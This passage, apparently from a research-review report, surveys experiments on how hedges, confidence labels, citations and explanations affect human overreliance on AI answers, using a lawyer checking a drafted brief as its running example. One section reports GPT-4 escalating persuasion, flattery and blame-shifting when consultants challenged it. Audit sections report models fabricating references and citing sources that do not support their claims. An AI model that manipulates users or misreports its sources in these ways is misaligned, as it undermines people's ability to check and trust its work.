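One of these groups saw no hedges. Another saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me," at the start of half of the answers. The third saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like," at the start of half. The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong.

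First-person hedges lowered participants' agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised their accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. With impersonal hedges, agreement was 77.6% and accuracy was 67.9%, but neither change was statistically significant. The group with no AI was the most accurate, at 74.2%, but the AI search engine the other groups used was wrong half the time.

The researchers then separated the questions the AI had answered correctly from the others. The table gives the share of questions participants got right.

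| What the participant saw | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI answer | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answer, in the group without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| First-person group: answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| First-person group: answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group: answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| Impersonal group: answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

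Because the hedges were placed at random, they could help only by changing what participants did next. In the first-person group, participants said they relied on their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Calibrated hedges would lead people to search more often when the answer was wrong, so they may help more than this experiment suggests.

The two kinds of hedge also seem to work differently. Compared with people who saw no hedges, the impersonal group caught more wrong answers only where those answers were hedged. The first-person group did better even on unhedged wrong answers, getting 43.6% right compared with 33.0%. People in the first-person group were also less keen to use the system again, and more of them blamed the uncertainty on the AI's limitations. Perhaps "I'm not sure" makes people doubt the assistant, while "it's not clear" makes them doubt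 one answer. If so, the impersonal wording would suit a signer who needs to find two weak claims among twelve, even though first-person wording did better overall. The two groups that saw hedges had fewer than 100 people each and this part of the analysis was exploratory, so the idea needs a direct test.

Participants' accounts of their own checking were unreliable. They said they had used the linked sources for about two thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about a third. One said that a link whose title agreed with the AI was enough confirmation. Lawyers might also overstate their checking if their firm asked whether they had read the cited cases.

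Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those introduced by "I am certain it's." They relied on 52% of answers introduced by "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those introduced by "I'm pretty certain it's," though most people would say these two phrases mean the same thing. Most of the paper's figures are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so part of that difference may be chance. Even so, an assistant that varied its phrasing for style could unintentionally change how much people rely on its answers.

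### Labels and percentages

A label outside the text avoids the problem of style. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested labels on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, and the wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. Depending on the group, the screenshot showed a high- or low-confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), icons for sources, icons with cautious or confident wording, or nothing extra.

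The signals barely changed how accurate participants thought the answers were. On a five-point scale, they rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Cautious wording had no detectably larger effect than a label. The study measured only belief, because participants had no task in which to check the answer. A small change in belief could still lead some people to look something up.

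The researchers also interviewed eight AI users, most of whom preferred percentages because they seemed more exact. In the experiment, though, participants trusted percentages slightly less than labels. The interviewees disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source.

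That ambiguity gets worse in a long document. If an assistant puts "80%" beside a paragraph with five claims, it might mean that one of the five is probably wrong, that there is a 20% chance of an error somewhere, or that each claim has an 80% chance of being right. In the last case, if the claims are independent, the chance that all five are right is only 33%. A percentage on each claim would at least make clear which text it refers to.

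When Warren and colleagues revealed that an answer was wrong, trust fell further among people who had seen the answer shown with high confidence. A developer might respond by making the labels more cautious, but if most claims are labelled low-confidence, the label becomes another general disclaimer.

### Scores, diagrams and coloured words

A single label may not show precisely enough where the doubt lies. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested more precise ways of showing it with 192 people in the United States, nearly all of them graduates and none in medical jobs. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, each shown with an answer from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Four of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in each answer or use a Google search panel beside it.

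The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four displays of the same answers. The first showed no uncertainty. The second used a red bar to show a single percentage that the model had estimated for the whole answer. The third showed a diagram of the central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The fourth shaded individual words in red, using darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability. People in this group could hover over a word to see its score and move a slider to hide the weaker shading.

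| Display | Agreed with AI | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading words increased agreement with the AI by about six points whether the AI was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm cancelled out. The rise in overall agreement was statistically significant, but the researchers compared three displays on about a dozen measures, so one result of that size could be due to chance.

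The diagram changed behaviour more clearly. People clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, down from 55.7%, and searched the web for 24.7%, down from 34.2%. They didn't finish noticeably faster, so they probably spent the time they saved on the diagram. They were also less confident in their own answers than people who saw no display of uncertainty.

Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. They think the coloured words reassured people about particular parts of the text, and that people treated the diagram as a substitute for opening a source. Some participants' comments support this. One who saw the diagram said further checking seemed unnecessary because the AI had summarised all the key information.

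A rival explanation is that the displays contained poor information. The researchers left the models' uncertainty estimates uncorrected because they wanted to test what current systems might show, and they accept that better estimates could produce different behaviour. Poor information is quite a convincing explanation for the results with shaded words, because a word's probability measures how predictable the word is, not whether the claim is true. If an assistant copied "March 14" from the witness statement, the date would be highly predictable and the display would leave it unshaded, whether or not it was correct. A harmless word might turn red because three synonyms would have fitted equally well.

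The explanation works less well for the single percentage. The four wrong answers had displayed uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. The wrong answer had the higher figure in 11 of the 12 possible pairings between these two groups. Someone who chose the opposite answer whenever uncertainty exceeded 50% would have got five of these seven questions right. The participants had a fairly good signal and apparently made little use of it, although seven answers are far too few to measure calibration.

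Participants may not have known what the number meant, and some complained about this. Checking may also have been too hard. One participant who reported searching carefully and feeling very confident got only half the questions right, and others found broken or irrelevant links. If the links didn't help, clicking far fewer of them would do no harm, which would explain why accuracy held up in the group with the diagram. That group also ran web searches for 34% of wrong answers and 16% of right ones, while people who saw no uncertainty searched for both at rates that didn't differ significantly. So the diagram may have helped people choose what to check, but the checks didn't work well enough for this to matter.

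In a law office, the links in a good draft would lead to the right page, and the reader would understand it. Each click should then catch more errors, which would also make clicking fewer links more harmful.

Highlighting can help people who know the subject if it marks the right thing. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment in which programmers worked faster when software highlighted the AI-written code they would probably need to edit. The software chose what to highlight by predicting edits, not by finding words to which the model had assigned a low probability. In a legal brief, the equivalent would be to highlight the sentences that lawyers most often correct.

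### Doctors with a traffic light

The follow-up trial by Qazi's group, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, is the best evidence on professionals. Its 72 physicians each assessed six fictional cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the recommendations. According to the trial's registry entry, participants needed at least ten hours of training on AI, half the minimum in the group's first trial.

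As a general warning, the doctors in the treatment group were told how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light. The researchers produced the rating and the light by averaging the assessments of three language models from different families. The control group saw only the recommendations.

Reviewers scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the research team's first trial, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14 points, so the nudge may recover a useful part of that loss, though the two trials used different models and participants.

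The 7.6-point gain is an average over cases with flawed advice and cases with sound advice. If the nudge made no difference when the advice was sound, it added about 15 points when the advice was flawed. If it also made doctors doubt sound advice and do four points worse on those cases, the gain on flawed advice would be about 19. The difference matters to a signer because most advice in ordinary use is sound, so even a small loss on sound cases could outweigh a large gain on rare flawed ones.

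Doctors also received both parts of the nudge together, so the traffic light's separate effect is unknown. It was probably the more useful part, since the benchmark figure was the same for every case and couldn't show a doctor which recommendation to question. A trial could measure each part's effect by giving one group the traffic light, one the benchmark figure, one both and one neither.

The source of the ratings probably matters too. In Villavicencio's study, the model that wrote the answer also produced the percentages, while the ratings in this trial came from several models. A second model doesn't miss all the same errors as the first. But the researchers in this trial had inserted the errors into otherwise competent advice, and another good model may detect those easily. Other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself, because they learned from much of the same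 text. All three could then agree on wrong advice, and the light would be green.

### Choosing a hedge for a draft

The results are hard to rank because the studies differ in so many ways. Cautious wording improved accuracy for lay people who could search, percentages and word shading didn't, and a combined signal helped doctors. The differences may owe as much to the questions and the quality of the signals as to the format. For a legal draft, however, the formats also have some practical differences. An assistant could express doubt about the dismissal date in three ways:

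- **Wording:** The company apparently dismissed Ortiz on March 14.
- **Number:** The company dismissed Ortiz on March 14 (60%).
- **Mark with a reason:** The company dismissed Ortiz on March 14. *Check against the dismissal letter, file p. 88, which gives March 4.*

Lawyers write "apparently" all the time, so a tired reader could take the first version as style and leave the word in the brief. The number in the second version is easier to notice and lets the lawyer rank the claims, but it doesn't show what to do about them. Somebody will also delete it before filing, and local counsel will then see a plain statement of fact. The third version gives the lawyer a way to check the doubtful claim in about a minute.

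The experiments didn't test this third kind of mark on signers, so the case for it rests on reasoning about trade-offs. But it fits what users asked for. Warren's interviewees wanted to know what a confidence rating was based on, and one suggested bolding the parts of an answer that needed fact-checking. An assistant can give a reason only when it has one, such as a conflict between documents or a source it couldn't open. For a vague doubt about how a jury will react, a number or a cautious phrase may be the best it can do.

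### When a hedge becomes a licence to skip

Marking some claims as doubtful implies that the others are safer. One participant in Kim's study said, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." An interviewee in Warren's study took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

Those participants were lay people, but professionals can react similarly. In Sánchez's review, British breast-screening readers found far fewer cancers when the AI had failed to mark them than when reading the same cases without AI.

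Skipping unmarked claims is sensible if the marks are good. Suppose the lawyer would normally use the ninety minutes to check six of the twelve claims, which catches 45% of the errors on average. Checking only two marked claims lets the lawyer file the brief an hour earlier, but the catch rate falls unless those two claims contain at least half of all the errors. The well-calibrated marks in the earlier example easily meet this condition, but marks placed at random would cut the catch rate to 15%.

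The errors in the employment brief show how marks could fail. An assistant that had read only the witness statement would have no reason to doubt March 14, so it would leave claim 9 unmarked. Claim 2 would also look safe, because its rule appears in the older cases and the brief has no sentence about the missing appeal decision to mark. The lawyer might get a useful mark on claim 5 but file the other two errors with more confidence than if the brief had no marks.

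More specific wording could reduce the risk. A lawyer who reads "high confidence" may move on without checking, while "date matches the witness statement; dismissal letter not opened" shows what is left to check. The lawyer can also test the marks by checking one or two unmarked claims, chosen at random, in each brief. If, over a few dozen briefs, those claims are wrong about as often as the marked ones, the marks are no better than a disclaimer and the lawyer should stop using them to decide what to skip.

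## Experiments on sources, explanations and persuasive framing

A note such as "dismissal letter not opened" is most useful when the lawyer can open the letter right away. Besides marking doubt, an assistant can attach sources to a claim, explain why the claim is right, or defend it when the lawyer objects. Each of these can help a reader find an error but can also make the error more believable. Most of the experiments again tested members of the public, so they are better evidence about how people react to a design than about how many mistakes a lawyer would catch.

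### Citations that nobody opens

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some groups saw links to relevant web pages, and others saw links picked at random from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

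The software searched Google for the finished answer and attached the top results as links, so the model had not used even the relevant ones when writing the answer.

Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Even random links raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Checking meant hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so even then they may not have opened the page.

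When people checked a random link, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citation. Random links may therefore raise trust mainly among people who don't check them, although people who already doubted an answer were probably more likely to check. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, so it can't show how many people accepted a wrong answer because of a citation.

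*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar habits among users of several chatbots. ChatGPT had the highest hover and click rates on references, at about 22% and 12%. Users were mostly satisfied even with systems whose references were less accurate.

Łajewska and Balog (2026) found in *Trust Me on This* that sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored sources when the question was subjective.

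### Sources and explanations compared

After its study of hedges, Sunnie Kim's group ran a second experiment that also measured accuracy. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each and showed them an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. The sources were real and relevant. The table gives the share of questions that participants got right.

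| Added to the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong.

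On these figures, sources alone produce more correct final answers if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation do better above that. A company that tested a good model for overall accuracy would therefore add the explanation, even though readers would then catch fewer of the AI's errors. That may be a bad choice for a signer, because doubting a correct claim takes only a few minutes, while filing a false one can lead to a sanction.

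Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, and 45 clicked one in all four tasks that offered them. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Even those who clicked got most of these questions wrong. A link opens a whole page, and the reader still has to find the right sentence in it.

People also seem to check more when someone is watching. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people who explained their thinking aloud as they worked clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, compared with 25.8% in the online experiment.

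Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the answer was that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, so the share is about half. Participants got 30.3% of questions right when a wrong answer's explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% when it was consistent. They could spot the contradictions without leaving the page. But the researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions may have been easier.

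### A link to a document or a passage on the page

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants saw a claim and an AI's verdict on it, and could click to open two hidden passages of evidence before accepting or declining the verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 15% of participants opened a source every time they could, and 61% never opened one.

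The passages may not explain the whole difference, because the people who saw them only had to judge whether the AI was right, while Kim's participants had to answer the questions themselves. Still, *When Should I Trust This?*, the study of confidence labels, similarly concludes from earlier research that people often ignore links to outside pages but engage more with evidence built into the answer. People who trusted the AI more used the evidence less, so as an assistant improves and lawyers come to trust it, they may stop opening even the passages one click away.

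*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a floating window showing the steps and results of a data analysis. Participants rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had the analysis code or no explanation. The researchers think this was because the steps were easier to access than the code. Such citations might also help an auditor check a total in a draft report.

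*HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts that supported an AI's answers to arithmetic and reading problems. With the highlights, people judged the answers about 15 seconds faster but were more likely to accept them. If the assistant highlighted "March 14" in the witness statement, the lawyer might confirm the wrong date faster instead of catching the error.

The only test here with professional researchers had less encouraging results for showing source passages. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into claims and compares them with the claims and evidence in the papers. Twenty-six researchers used both this tool and ordinary citations. They trusted the AI's text less with the tool but edited it about as much as they did with citations. Time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface kept them from making much use of the evidence.

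The amount of editing is a crude measure, as it was for doctors' draft replies. Lower trust doesn't remove an error unless somebody then finds it. A quotation beside each claim in the Ortiz memo would help the lawyer only if the quotations loaded immediately and were short enough to read.

### Showing the evidence before the answer

People often read an AI's answer first and then look for evidence that agrees with it. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in five graduate students who used a chatbot with tables of evidence beside it. The researchers planted errors in the answers and warned the students that there might be some, but the students still tended to search the tables for words from the answer. One was satisfied after checking "a couple of strings of information."

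The researchers then built VArify, which shows the evidence first. It answers questions about food and health using FoodAtlas, a database of relationships extracted from more than 155,000 scientific papers. The user inspects the evidence in stages:

1. A few bullet points summarise the evidence that the software found, next to a diagram linking diseases, chemicals and foods.
2. The user ticks a box to certify that they have reviewed the evidence, and the answer appears.
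3. Names in the answer link to the diagram, where the user can expand a group to see individual relationships.
4. If a relationship looks doubtful, the user can open the sentence in the paper that it came from.
5. If the software searched for the wrong thing, the user can correct the search and get a new answer.

Six food scientists tried the software. One noticed that a question about heart disease had produced very little evidence, and found that the software had searched for "pulmonary heart disease," a narrower condition. Correcting the term brought up more results. The same scientist doubted a record that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and learned that researchers had injected the curcumin into the blueberries. But one participant found the delayed answer confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the tick box.

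Those were useful catches, but the study can't show whether VArify leads to more of them. It had no comparison group and no planted errors, and it didn't measure time or workload. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that VArify reduces overreliance. They also note that an AI writes the opening summary, so if it leaves out something important, users may overlook it too. A user's mistake in correcting the search can also carry over into the new answer.

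The food scientists noticed gaps in the evidence because they knew what should be there. VArify does not alert users to information that is missing from both the search results and their own knowledge. The same approach would work well for the dismissal date, since the lawyer would see the witness statement and the letter before reading a sentence that gives the date as March 14. But it would not alert a lawyer who had never heard of the appeal decision that the decision was missing.

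### When explanations make checking cheaper

By 2022, experiments had repeatedly failed to show that explanations reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues suspected that checking the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task alone. In five experiments with 731 people, they varied the effort using mazes like the one in Fok and Weld's argument.

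Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time. Some participants saw only its choice, while others also saw its route, which went through a wall whenever the choice was wrong. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, on a 50-by-50 grid, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits.

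The form of the explanation also affected how often people accepted wrong exits. When the researchers gave the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong exits about as often as with no explanation. When the line showing the route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody in a group of 15 accepted a wrong exit. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance.

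This fits the cost model well, since the drawn route lowers *c*, the cost of a check, and the bonus raises *L*, the loss from a mistake. But the explanations in these experiments always exposed the AI's errors, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The blue line is also a special case, because software that can detect the crossing could reject the route without a person checking it. Software can also catch some errors in legal drafts, such as a quotation that doesn't appear word for word in the cited decision, so the lawyer shouldn't have to check for those.

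### Explanations that are convincing and wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations that didn't always expose errors. They asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be hard to verify, and half were false. One group got no help, and three others saw ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, or both. A fifth group saw two GPT-3.5 explanations, one supporting the claim and one disputing it. The single explanations gave the right verdict 78% of the time.

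| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI's explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Participants saw the same kinds of claims whether or not they saw the explanation. Overall, they were about as accurate with explanations (74%) as with passages (73%), and much quicker, spending one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Adding the passages didn't significantly improve accuracy over the explanation alone, and participants then spent 2.7 minutes on each claim.

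The groups had only 16 people each, and GPT-3.5 is now very old. Newer experiments give a more mixed picture.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive, depending on their group. None of the explanations improved accuracy. People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the overall increase in reliance came from people following wrong predictions. Extreme persuasion didn't add to the effect, perhaps because participants found the exaggerated language unconvincing, but it slowed them down.

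*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured how often answers that people judged correct were wrong. People accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

By contrast, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations helped people with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With AI explanations, people corrected 47.5% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 27.5% when they saw only its answer. They also agreed with more of its right answers, 89.2% compared with 62.5%. Explanations by human experts helped less than the AI's.

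The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text and notice a step that doesn't follow. A table of a student's study hours and absences isn't enough to determine whether the student passed. For claim 5, an explanation could help a lawyer who has the relevant page of the decision on the screen. A lawyer who sees only the assistant's account of the decision may not be able to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

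### Arguments for and against

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing participants arguments for and against a claim raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. The model could argue convincingly for a false claim. When asked to support the claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it repeated that rank, although its argument against the claim correctly put him fifth. Sometimes both arguments reached the same verdict, which participants took as a sign that the model had no case for the other side.

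Later work also supports showing both sides. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, people who saw both the strengths and weaknesses of an answer had the lowest rate of misplaced trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which reasons to doubt an AI's prediction reduced overreliance.

Whether arguments on both sides are worth it for a signer depends on how common errors are. Suppose a firm's drafts contain 1,000 claims, 20 of them wrong, and its lawyers react as the crowd workers did. Compared with one-sided explanations, arguments on both sides would make them doubt about four more of the wrong claims and 137 more of the right ones. If each doubt leads to a fifteen-minute check that costs $50, the extra checks cost about $7,000. Using the earlier figures of a 90% chance of finding the error and a $20,000 loss, they prevent about $76,000 in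 losses. If only two of the 1,000 claims are wrong, they prevent only about $7,600, and the time spent reading the extra arguments could easily use up the difference.

Opposing arguments are probably most useful for judgments, such as whether a jury will believe a witness. To check the dismissal date, the lawyer only needs to see March 4 in the letter.

### An assistant that defends its answer

A lawyer who doubts claim 5 might ask the assistant whether the claim is right. Researchers at MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick studied what happened when 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants questioned GPT-4. The consultants used it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

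Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the model often defended its recommendation more strongly when consultants challenged it. At first it added statistics and analysis that supported its original conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the consultants hadn't asked for this material and that the amount could overwhelm them. If they kept pushing, the model apologised, complimented them and assured them of its effort and openness, but didn't change its conclusion. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, its own credibility and its rapport with the user.

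Some replies looked like concessions. The model apologised for errors but called them minor, or told a consultant "You are correct in your assessment" while keeping its recommendation. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion but suggested that the consultant had failed to provide the financial data.

This kind of defence can make checking take longer. If the lawyer asked whether the decision in claim 5 supports the point, the assistant might thank the lawyer for a careful question and cite four more cases, which would leave the lawyer with five citations to check instead of one.

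The study is limited evidence about current assistants because it covered one older model and one business task. The researchers also had to decide which replies counted as persuasion. Showing a calculation can be a persuasive tactic, but it can also be a reasonable answer to a fair question, especially if the original answer was right. The study had no randomised comparison between consultants who challenged the model and those who didn't. The longest arguments may have come from the hardest disagreements, which would make the replies seem to escalate. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants made a worse recommendation because of the model's replies.

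### Why asking "are you sure?" is a poor check

Language models can also change their answers too easily. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which models often did so when users challenged them, reworded the question or just asked it again. This failure differs from the one in the consulting study, and both could occur in the same product, depending on the question and how the user asks it.

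Suppose a lawyer asks "are you sure?" about 1,000 claims, 20 of which are wrong. If the assistant defends every claim, all 20 errors remain. If it withdraws half of them regardless of whether they are true, it withdraws 10 wrong claims and 490 right ones. Either way, 2% of the claims it still defends are wrong, the same as before the lawyer asked.

A better assistant might stand by 95% of its right claims and 60% of its wrong ones. It would withdraw eight wrong claims and 49 right ones, and 1.3% of the remaining claims would be wrong. That is some improvement, but if the lawyer deleted every withdrawn claim, the brief would lose about six right claims for each wrong one.

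Asking for evidence is more useful than asking for reassurance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of 489,283 exchanges with chatbots, distinguishes users who check an answer, for example by asking "Where does it say that?", from those who dispute it. It notes that a user who asks for confirmation may only be consulting the same system that made the claim. If the system quotes a passage instead, the lawyer can compare it with the original document.

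For the dismissal date, the lawyer could ask for every document in the file that mentions when Ortiz left, then open the letter. A leading question such as "Wasn't it March 4?" is riskier, because an assistant that is easily swayed might agree just as readily to March 24. For the missing appeal decision, the lawyer should search a legal database directly. The consulting study also recommends checking facts outside the chat.

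## Audits of what models write

When a lawyer asks a model for the passage behind a claim, the passage helps only if it supports the claim. Confidence figures can mislead if they are badly calibrated, and so can displayed reasoning if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested all three by auditing what models write, separately from how readers react to it.

### How to score citations

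An auditor splits an answer into separate claims, opens each cited source and judges whether it supports the claim it is cited for. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support their claims. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that have a supporting citation. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) traces both measures to a 2023 paper by Gao and colleagues.

Suppose a memo makes ten factual claims. Eight have one citation each, two have none, and six of the eight citations support their claims. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Deleting the two bad citations would raise precision to 100%, but recall would stay at 60% because four claims would still lack support. Neither score would show that the appeal decision is missing.

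The scores also depend on how strict the grader is. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) tells its AI grader to count a citation as relevant if the source supports some key points of the statement. A court decision could pass if it supported the lawyer's general rule but not the exception in the same sentence. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose. One example is a court decision that a higher court has since overruled.

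### Medical answers

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest medical audit. It used software called SourceCheckup to check seven models' answers to 800 questions, a total of 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers weren't fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers weren't fully supported.

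Those two figures for GPT-4o suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If they were scattered at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time, but more than half of the answers were fully supported. A doctor who finds one bad citation in a draft therefore has reason to check the others more carefully.

Newer models still invent references. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) found fabricated references in 10.2% to 98.4% of responses, depending on the model. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. Fabrication may also be more common where checking is harder. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination*, about 62% of GPT-5.0's citations to journal articles were fully verifiable, compared with 36% of its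 citations to books.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and checked separately whether their citations existed and whether they supported the claims. Nearly all the citations existed, except those from one model that invented clinical trial identifiers. But only 37.4% of 4,649 real citations fully supported the claim, while 46.7% supported part of it and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Answers that cited a wrong paper were not detectably worse grounded in other ways, so a reader can't assume the citations are right because the rest of the answer is sound.

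### Research agents

A research agent searches the web repeatedly and writes a long report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine public search and research systems on 303 questions and reported results as of August 27, 2025. It measured *citation accuracy*, which is the same as precision, and *citation thoroughness*, which differs from recall. Thoroughness measures how often, when a listed source supports a statement, the answer cites that source for that statement.

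In the worked example, four of the answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. The answer could have made ten accurate citations to its listed sources and made four of them, so thoroughness is 40%. A signer may not need high thoroughness. If three sources support each claim and the assistant cites only the best one, thoroughness is 33%, but every claim still has enough evidence.

GPT-5's deep research mode did best, with 79.1% citation accuracy, and 12.5% of its relevant statements had no support in any listed source. With ordinary web search, GPT-5's citation accuracy was 31.4%, and 58.9% of its relevant statements had no such support. The quality of a model's citations can therefore depend on the product mode, which a lawyer may not notice when choosing from a menu.

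Some of the other figures are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's research mode had 58.0% citation accuracy, which is three or four accurate citations per answer on the paper's averages. But the paper reports that 97.5% of the relevant statements in Perplexity's answers had no supporting source. Both could be true if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the grader considered irrelevant to the question, but that seems odd. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another.

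*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit from the accounting and consulting firm PwC. The researchers gave 14 models research questions and told them to cite sources. They then checked whether each cited link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link worked | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
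|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Nearly half of GPT-5.4's citations led to a working page that was on topic but didn't support the claim. Claude Opus 4.6 did much worse than the older Opus 4.5.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from two to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts when they have many sources to combine. If so, a signer might get a draft that is easier to check by asking several narrow questions than by asking for one exhaustive report.

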